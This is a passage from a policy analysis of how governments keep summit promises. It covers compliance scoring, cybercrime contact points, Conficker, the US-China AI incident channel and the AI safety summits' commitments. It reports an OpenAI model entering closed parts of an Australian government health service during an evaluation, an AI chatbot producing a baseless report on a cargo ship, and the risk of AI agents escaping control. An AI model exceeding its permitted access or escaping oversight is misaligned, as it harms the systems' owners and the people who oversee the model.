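The second report of the Quarles review, published in October 2026, examined how the FSB could make policy in ways that governments are more likely to adopt, whereas the original request was about monitoring. The interim report's findings support this change, because monitoring had shown which countries were late without making them any quicker. For instance, if a recommendation asks for data that members cannot legally collect, officials should find out while they are still drafting it. The Basel Committee tests its drafts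 on real banks, but it has no equivalent test of whether a legislature or a finance minister will accept the result.

### Scoring summit promises on every subject

The FSB follows up on financial reforms, but most summit promises have no comparable body to track them. The main record of compliance comes from the G7 Research Group and the G20 Research Group, both based at the University of Toronto. Their analysts, many of them students, identify the promises in a summit's documents, select some to assess, and look at what each member did before the next summit. A member gets plus one for full compliance, zero for partial compliance or work in progress, and minus one for doing nothing or doing the opposite. The score for a promise is the average across members. The groups convert it to a percentage by adding one, dividing by two and multiplying by 100, so an average of zero becomes 50 per cent.

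The compliance score for a summit promise can depend heavily on how the analyst reads the facts. In 2008 the G20 pledged not to raise new trade barriers, and by Drezner's account 17 of the 20 members soon broke the pledge. If each of the 17 gets minus one and the other three get plus one, the average is minus 0.7 and the score is 15 per cent. But an analyst could argue that the new barriers touched less than 1 per cent of world trade and that most members had otherwise kept their markets open, and so give the 17 zero for partial compliance. The average is then plus 0.15 and the score is 57.5 per cent.

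Across all subjects, the G20's average is about 71 per cent. Partly kept promises earn half credit, so this does not mean that seven promises in ten were fully kept. For example, a promise that nine members keep fully and eleven keep partly scores 72.5 per cent, even though fewer than half the members have done all that their leaders promised. The derivatives promise would have scored reasonably well at the end of 2012 because, although almost nobody had met the deadline, most governments had laws or drafts under way. Work in progress gets a raw score of zero, which converts to 50 per cent.

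The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels examined the economic promises that G7 leaders made between 1975 and 1989 and found that governments had delivered only about a third of what they promised. Compliance was highest for promises on trade and energy and lowest for those on exchange rates.

Some of the gap between a third and 71 per cent comes from how the scores are converted to percentages. Von Furstenberg and Daniels also gave negative scores when a country moved the wrong way, so their 0.32 is comparable to the G20's average before conversion, about 0.42. The Toronto formula would convert 0.32 to 66 per cent.

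The two exercises still measure different things. The economists judged results, so a promise to lower inflation counted as a failure if inflation rose, even if the government had tried hard and an oil shock had ruined the effort. The Toronto groups mostly judge actions, so a government that passes a programme can get the full score before anyone knows whether the programme works. Both approaches are defensible. Judging a government by results is harsh when it does not control inflation, but a safety promise is worth little if the resulting action does not reduce the danger. The two samples also cover different subjects and periods, so comparing them does not show that leaders have become more reliable.

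Neither method can show what a summit caused. A member gets plus one even for a law that its parliament was already going to pass. Members can therefore score highly on shallow promises, a problem Downs and colleagues warned about in treaties.

### Whether a ministerial meeting helps

Researchers at the Toronto groups have looked for things that a summit's host can control and that go with higher scores. One candidate is a meeting of ministers on the same subject in the same year. Promises backed by such a meeting tend to score higher. If the meetings cause the difference, leaders' promises do better when ministers have worked on them, which matters for comparing venues.

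It is reasonable to expect governments to keep more of their summit promises when ministers have prepared them first. Ministers know what their departments can do, and their officials have usually found the worst problems in a text before leaders see it. Ministers also have to meet the foreign colleagues they made the agreement with again, which gives them a reason to carry it out. The G7's 2023 code for AI developers, for example, went through ministers before leaders approved it.

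On some subjects, however, compliance with promises was no higher, and sometimes lower, in years with a ministerial meeting. Differences between averages can also be less meaningful than they look. In a group of twenty, one member moving from partial to full compliance raises a promise's score by 2.5 points, so a five-point gap could come from two countries, or from two generous scoring decisions by an analyst.

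The more serious difficulty is that hosts do not assign ministerial meetings at random. Suppose promises on one subject always score 80 per cent, and its ministers meet before nine summits out of ten. Promises on a second subject always score 60 per cent, and its ministers meet before one summit in ten. The meetings make no difference to either score, yet promises with a meeting behind them average 78 per cent and those without one average 62 per cent. The 16-point gap comes entirely from which subjects have the meetings. Finance resembles the first subject. Its ministers meet several times a year, but it also has central banks, permanent committees and existing laws, any of which could explain a good score.

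Comparing years within one subject removes that problem, and the conflicting results matter most in this comparison. But a host that calls a meeting of, say, health ministers probably does so in a year when governments already care about health, so they might have acted anyway. Ministers can also raise the score by drafting promises for leaders to sign that almost every government will keep. They have good reason to include measures their departments have already planned and to leave out anything that would provoke a fight with the treasury.

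The selection of promises adds to the uncertainty. A large summit may produce hundreds of promises, too many for the analysts to assess, and those they choose tend to be prominent and clear enough to score. Prominent subjects are also more likely to have a ministerial meeting. A vague promise to cooperate may be left out of the sample, or may score a plus one on the strength of a single workshop. A better test would choose promises at random, rate how demanding each one was before looking at the outcome, and then compare demanding promises with and without a meeting. The published association does not establish that meetings improve compliance, though I think a modest benefit is likely in subjects where ministers control the budget and the law.

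Bank regulation suggests a limit to that benefit. G20 finance ministers and central bank governors kept meeting throughout the delays to Basel III. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, wrote to them in April, August and October 2026, with the October letter coming before their meeting in Bangkok. Regular meetings kept the subject on the agenda and gave monitors officials to report to, but they did not give the United States a reason to adopt a rule that its largest banks opposed.

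## Emergency contact channels, from computer crime to AI incidents

An emergency contact channel lets one party warn another, or ask for its help, at any hour. A government might need one when a hacker is about to delete evidence or a piece of software is out of control. By contrast, governments took years to write the Basel rules into law, and a delay of a few months seldom mattered. Police forces, companies and heads of government have all set up emergency channels, so these channels allow a fairly direct comparison of what leaders and officials produce.

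An emergency contact channel has five parts. Each side names an office that is staffed at all times. The two sides agree on how serious an incident must be before one contacts the other, what the message contains, and what the receiver must do with it. They also test the channel regularly, because contact details go out of date. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It was a teleprinter link, and operators at both ends sent test messages around the clock.

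The receiver's duty to answer is the easiest part of an emergency channel to leave out. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China declined, although the two governments had set up a defence telephone link about fifteen years earlier.

### Freezing the evidence of a computer crime

The oldest of these channels for computer trouble grew out of a group of senior experts, whom the leaders of the G7 and Russia asked in 1995 to study cross-border organised crime. The experts formed a subgroup on high-tech crime in January 1997, and the G8's justice and interior ministers approved its ten-point action plan in Washington that December. Under the plan, each country would designate a contact available 24 hours a day. The leaders endorsed the plan at their Birmingham summit in May 1998.

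Suppose a bank in Rome discovers on a Friday evening that someone has broken into its accounts through a rented server in Ohio. The hosting company's connection records would show where the intruder came from, but the company deletes them after a few days. A formal request for evidence would have to pass through two justice ministries and a court, and would arrive months too late. So the Italian police call the American contact point, in the Justice Department's computer crime section, and a lawyer there tells the company to keep the records while Italy sends its formal request.

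The Ohio company does not hand over any data until an American court or official approves. This probably explains much of the network's success, since the country that receives the call gives up almost nothing by agreeing and can decide later whether to share anything. The threshold is also simple, as an investigator only has to believe that data relevant to a crime may disappear.

The network grew from the eight founders to about 70 members by the mid-2010s. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, turned the practice into law. Article 35 requires every party to name a contact point with trained and equipped staff, available at any hour. According to the convention's official commentary, the G8 network was the model. Under Article 29, a party that receives a valid request to preserve data must ensure that the data is kept for at least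 60 days. More than 80 countries have joined the convention, but Russia and China have not.

Article 41 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime sets up a similar network. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Russia, which proposed the treaty, and China have both signed. It comes into force only after 40 ratifications. Human rights groups object that governments could use its powers to obtain evidence for any offence that carries a sentence of four years or more, which in some countries includes criticising the government. If they are right, contact points will find it harder to approve requests without close review as more countries join.

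The G8 network has lasted nearly thirty years and survived Russia's expulsion from the G8 in 2014. Its effect is harder to establish, because governments publish little about individual requests. It speeds up only the freezing of data, not formal requests for evidence. In 2014 the committee of Budapest Convention members reported that these requests normally took between six months and two years, and that investigators abandoned many of them.

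### What the Conficker group stopped

Conficker was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It appeared in November 2008, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows and infected millions of computers within months. Each day every infected machine calculated a new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's operators needed to register only one of those names to give orders to the whole network.

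Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm generated its list of domain names, so they could calculate the names for any future date. Microsoft, security firms, universities, domain name companies and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, formed the Conficker Working Group and announced it in February 2009. Members registered the names before the worm's creators could. China's national registry took part alongside the American companies.

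The malware's authors responded with a new version. From 1 April 2009 it would generate 50,000 names a day, spread over more than a hundred national endings such as .fr and .dk, and each machine would try 500 of them. The group now had to block about 1.5 million names a month instead of 7,500, and needed the help of registries it had never dealt with. ICANN and the group's volunteers persuaded about a hundred of them to help within weeks. A single unblocked name would now give the malware's authors control of only about 1 per cent of infected machines in a day, or about 10,000 out of a million, whereas under the old version it could reach all of them.

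The response to Conficker shows that a contact channel is much easier to run when the message is exact. The group sent each registry a list of names and dates, and the registry's task was to block them. No one had to decide whether the threat was serious enough or who was behind it. The group had no formal threshold or legal authority, and relied on people who mostly knew and trusted one another.

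*Lessons Learned*, the group's review of its own work, published in 2011 with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, counts preventing the malware's authors from taking control of the infected machines as the group's greatest success. The group did block the main route, but in April 2009 the malware's authors used another, in which infected machines passed files directly to one another, to install spam software and a fake antivirus program on some of them.

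According to the review, the group's greatest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. More than five million computers still carried the older versions when the review was finished in 2010. Registries could block a name centrally, but cleaning a computer required its owner to act, and many owners did not know their computers were infected. The same dependence on individual action held back the filtering of false internet routes. Participants also complained about governments, and one described the American government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

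### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In the computer crime network, both sides want to catch the criminal. The United States and China had a harder problem in 2015, because the American complaint was about the Chinese state itself. Chinese hackers had been stealing designs and business plans from American companies for years, and the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets to help its own companies.

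To support the promise, the leaders agreed that ministers would meet twice a year to review how each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime, and that a hotline would handle requests that had stalled. Limiting the hotline to stalled requests was sensible, since the others went through ordinary offices and didn't need a senior official. The ministers met three times, in December 2015 and in June and December 2016, and officials spent much of 2016 setting up the hotline.

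The pledge covered commercial theft but not spying for reasons of state, so the theft of some 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which came to light that summer, would not have broken it. Violations were hard to prove because they depended on the thief's intent to help a company, and an intruder who copies the plans of a jet engine may be working for an air force, a manufacturer or both.

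The security company FireEye, in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and found that these break-ins had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

Several other explanations for the drop remain. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hacking units under central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to steal for private clients. The threat of sanctions was strongest in the weeks before the summit. FireEye also cautioned that the remaining groups had become more selective and harder to notice, so some of the drop may have come from intrusions going undetected.

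If the earlier trend is the baseline, as Downs and colleagues proposed for treaties, the pledge deserves little credit. It may be fairer to give the negotiations some credit, because Chinese officials knew in advance that the subject would dominate the summit. The public record isn't enough to separate an agreement's effect from the effect of the threats that produced it.

The relapse is better documented. The Trump administration and China reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was well outside the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and said that the campaign broke the 2015 pledge. China had kept the pledge for about three years at most. By then the two governments were in a trade war, the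 meetings had stopped, and China had much less reason to avoid angering the United States.

### AI talks from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting dedicated to AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to hold it when they met in California the previous November. Officials from the White House and the State Department raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round under Biden is publicly known.

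The leaders' meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 produced more. After Biden and Xi met, both governments announced that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May, an American arms control official had publicly urged China to make this commitment, which the United States, Britain and France had already made. Officials had therefore prepared the request, but China agreed to it only when the leaders met. The commitment is short and clear, but nobody can inspect a nuclear command system to check it. It probably changed little, because neither country was known to be planning to let a machine decide.

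Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety, and that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and weak points. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a less cooperative reason at the time, doubting that there would be any discussion if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

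The details came out of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Afterwards Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal channel with an emergency line, and on the need to deal with risks such as AI agents that escape human control, Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry confirmed only that the two countries had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). That same day, a New York Times reporter was still asking the foreign ministry to confirm the hotline, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

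Xi was in Washington by then, and confirmation came within two days. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements. Each announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government used "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", which allowed for an earlier meeting, while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

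### The cargo ship

Huxiu connects the channel with a story that CNN broke on 18 September, two days before the New York talks. In the spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an intelligence analyst at US special operations command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and a boarding party was ready when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter. Neither government has linked the story to the agreement, so the connection is based on the timing.

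Even if the link is wrong, the cargo ship is a useful case for judging the channel. Bessent has described a line on which each government warns the other about serious incidents involving its own AI models. That line would not have helped here, because nobody in Washington knew that a model had made a serious error until the senior analyst caught it while checking the report, and by then there was no emergency left to report. It would have helped more if an American officer had called a Chinese one to ask what the ship was carrying, but a navy that suspects a ship of smuggling weapons parts is unlikely to warn the owner's government before boarding it.

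The channel is better suited to another danger. If an AI agent developed in one country escaped its developers' control and started attacking computers in the other, the victims might mistake this for a deliberate attack by a foreign state. A quick call with technical details could prevent retaliation.

### Did the November dialogue meet?

The September text had little detail, partly by design. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The person said that time had been very short and that the two governments planned to settle specific questions in November. The account listed those questions: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not.

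On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' report of the speech, carried in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would fill a gap, since China does not belong to the Network of government testing institutes. But Bessent was describing an American agenda, and a week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that China's summary of the agreement did not list testing and that the governments had announced no date for the session.

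Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

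The next day, Bessent claimed a larger result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he applied the rule first to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations. An air defence system that automatically fires on an incoming missile would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, whereas both governments announced the nuclear statement in 2024.

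By 5 December, no public report of a November session of the AI dialogue had appeared. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the session was still due that month. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, and the White House could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed to create in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that China's commerce ministry announced it six days later. If AI officials had held a formal session, the two governments would have had good reason to announce it too.

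### Which parts of the channel are settled

The table compares the cybercrime network with what the United States and China had made public about their AI channel by early December 2026.

| Working part | Cybercrime contact points | US-China AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Named staff | An office in each country, on duty at all hours | Not settled: Bessent leads for the United States, but neither government has named the office that would answer |
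| Threshold | Evidence of a crime may disappear | Not settled: "serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Message | Which data to keep, and who holds them | Not settled |
| Receiver's duty | Have the data kept, for at least 60 days under the Budapest Convention | Not settled |
| Tests | Real requests keep the offices in practice | None announced |

The two governments have agreed that there should be a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. Speeches over the next two months did not answer either question.

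The threshold is the hardest part to agree on. Huxiu describes a disagreement over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, with China unwilling to let the United States define the term alone. An incident in June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients, according to EconoTimes. If the service had been Chinese, an American official might have seen a minor, harmless lapse, while a Chinese official might have seen an American AI system breaking into a government computer.

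In that case, OpenAI was in a position to know before the US government what its model had done. A government can only pass on what it has heard, so a fast line between governments is of little use if companies take weeks to report to their own authorities.

A government whose company has lost control of a model reveals a weakness by reporting the incident, and may face demands for compensation. It still has a good reason to call if the other side will notice the attack anyway, because an early explanation is more believable than a late one. It has much less reason if the damage might stay hidden. So even a well-designed channel would probably carry warnings about obvious incidents and miss some that are harder to detect. The cybercrime network avoids this problem because the caller is usually the victim.

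Rivalry makes both sides more careful. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent insisted that the competition would not harm the agreement on human control, and Huxiu reports that Greer kept chip controls off the agenda in September. So far the two issues have stayed separate, and Xi received Trump warmly despite the new limits, but this may change if relations worsen. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their faith in AI as a competitive advantage makes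 bold joint action very difficult.

G8 experts worked on high-tech crime for most of a year before their ministers approved the cybercrime network's contact points, and the leaders endorsed a scheme that officials already knew how to run. By contrast, Bessent and He agreed on the AI channel in a single round of trade talks, and the leaders announced it less than a week later. The leaders' involvement probably explains why China publicly agreed to a channel, since the officials in Geneva had not secured anything similar. But the leaders left the practical design to officials who, as far as outsiders can tell, have not started on it.

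Governments could set up part of that design without agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. Each could name an office, exchange telephone numbers and send a weekly test message, much as Washington and Moscow did in 1963 despite their many other disagreements. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, make a similar point in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to discuss tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January, which would leave less time for an incident channel.

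## What the AI summits promised and what followed

The AI summits have tried to bring in governments beyond the two in the Washington-Beijing incident channel, along with the companies that build the models. Four summits in a little over two years have produced several declarations, a set of company pledges and a scientific report, and these have had very different results.

### Bletchley's two texts

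Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration, which New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The participants resolved to study these risks together, build policies to deal with them and meet again in 2024. Except for the promise to meet again, these commitments are too general for anyone to judge whether a government has kept them.

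A second text, which China did not join, contained a more specific promise. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other companies on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test the most advanced models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be used, and to develop common standards "in due course". Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its own contribution.

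Three years later, governments do test models, but mostly under agreements with individual companies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US government's testing centre in 2024, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate voluntary scheme, under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order puts the Treasury and the security agencies in charge and does not mention testing. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new scheme would be connected to the testing centre's work.

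### A promise by sixteen companies

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. About 30 governments took part, according to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* by GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance. The leaders who signed the Seoul Declaration represented the ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

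The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model gives real help in building chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this a first. The law firm Freshfields noted at the time that China did not sign and that the ministers aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit. That summit ended without agreed thresholds.

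Companies promised more than the governments did. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit, nearly nine months later. In the framework, the company had to explain how it would handle severe risks from its most capable models.

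Suppose a company worries that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It first sets a threshold, for instance that the model helps an untrained person as much as an expert assistant would. It tests the model before release, and where appropriate during training, to see how close it is to the threshold. It explains how it would reduce the risk, perhaps by filtering the model's answers and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The company may release the model if these measures bring the risk back below the threshold, but it has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all if they cannot.

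These commitments are unusually precise for a summit agreement. The signatories agreed to publish a document with specified contents by a deadline, and accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models, and several duties apply only "as appropriate". A company may also change its approach as long as it explains the reasons in public.

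### Which companies kept it

The deadline passed when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, found in its tracker that six of the sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The group named Meta, Mistral and xAI among the companies that had failed to meet some part of the commitments in a press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy carried as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta had published a framework, so a company could fail the group's test without ignoring the pledge.

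The record looks better if we count only publication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, and nine more companies had published one by March 2025, according to METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Some of the nine might have published eventually anyway, but Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all did so in the week before the Paris summit, which is good evidence that the deadline mattered.

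More companies had signed by then, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Twelve had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

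Two signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework as of July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed.

The frameworks that do exist are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

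Some of these low marks reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear engineers have had decades to work out their procedures and AI companies only a few years. Stelling and colleagues also graded documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. But all twelve companies did poorly on something they agreed to do at Seoul, scoring below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often set thresholds using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, so an outsider cannot tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

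### The promise to stop

The most demanding part of the Seoul text is the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control. Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023 in its first framework, which many other companies used as a model for their own. On 24 February 2026, five days after governments endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit, Anthropic published a new version of the framework without that promise.

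*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains the company's reasons for the change. Anthropic argued that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. If it stopped and others did not, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The old rule also gave the company a reason to deny that its models had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it would have triggered very expensive protections or a halt. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive made the same point about competitors to TIME.

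Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to publish an assessment of its models' overall risk every three to six months. The earlier promise had also been weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let the company relax its protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

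By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments is arguable. The commitments allow companies to make changes if they explain them publicly, but a threshold loses its purpose when a company no longer promises to stop there.

Downs and colleagues' argument about treaties fits this case well. Writing a document takes little effort and no company loses by going first, so most signatories wrote one. Stopping work on a valuable model is worthwhile only if competitors stop too, and nobody at Seoul had the job of checking whether they did or punishing those that did not. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a joint slowdown, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. According to the Future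 of Life Institute, their conditions were that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. The companies did not define what would start or end a pause. Only governments could arrange such a pause, and no summit has yet put it on the agenda.

### Which parts became law

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, welcomed the pledge in 2024 but thought it would need regulation to support it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Within two years, some of the promises were matched by similar legal requirements.

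| What companies promised at Seoul | Later legal duty |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California (in force since January 2026) and New York (from January 2027) require large developers to publish one; in the EU, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act give theirs to the EU's AI Office |
| Follow the framework | California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework |
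| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the threshold | No such ban in California; under the EU code, companies go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable |
| No promise to report serious incidents to governments | Reports within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and 2 to 15 days under the EU code, depending on severity |

The EU has the best-documented link to Seoul. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's Martin School, states that the EU's code of practice built on the commitments companies had made at the summits. Bengio, one of the memo's many authors, was well placed to know, since he chaired a group that drafted the code.

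Seoul's connection to the American laws is less direct. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California and New York as well as the EU's. California's legislators noted in their act that the main developers already published frameworks voluntarily. But Anthropic had published the first one eight months before Seoul, so legislators could have drawn on the practice without any summit. Seoul spread the practice from three companies to twelve, which made it easier to treat as normal and to require of everyone. That influence is plausible, but for New York in particular, the documented source is the companies' practice, and the law only resembles the Seoul text. Incident reporting came from elsewhere, since the Seoul signatories promised only to "work toward information sharing".

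Laws have made the duty to publish frameworks more durable, but they may also make the frameworks more cautious, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation in California. Anthropic now has a compliance document for its statutory duties, separate from its more ambitious voluntary policy.

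### A report commissioned by governments and written by scientists

The Bletchley summit also commissioned a review of the evidence. The British government told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on what the most capable models can do and what risks they pose. An interim version came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The report is now called the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and its second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

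The arrangement resembles the one for climate science, but governments have a smaller role. Around a hundred scientists and other experts write and review the text. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, named representatives to an advisory panel for the first full edition, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. Like the IETF's engineers, they do not need every government to accept the wording.

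The US, which has the most advanced AI companies, no longer backed the report when the 2026 edition came out, according to Chatham House. American scientists still contribute, and Britain has continued to pay for the report's secretariat through a change of government.

The scientific report is not binding, so its effect depends on people using it. Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that California had drawn on it, along with the state's own expert report, in writing its rules on incident reporting. They also said that the scientific report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks had entered Chinese AI law and was shaping how Chinese officials track incidents. These are anonymous remarks from a private meeting, and confirming them would require a close comparison of the texts. If they are right, the report has reached lawmakers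 in two rival countries that have signed hardly any common AI rules.

### Paris and the two refusals

Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi co-chaired the third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit and given it five tracks, only some of which covered safety: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

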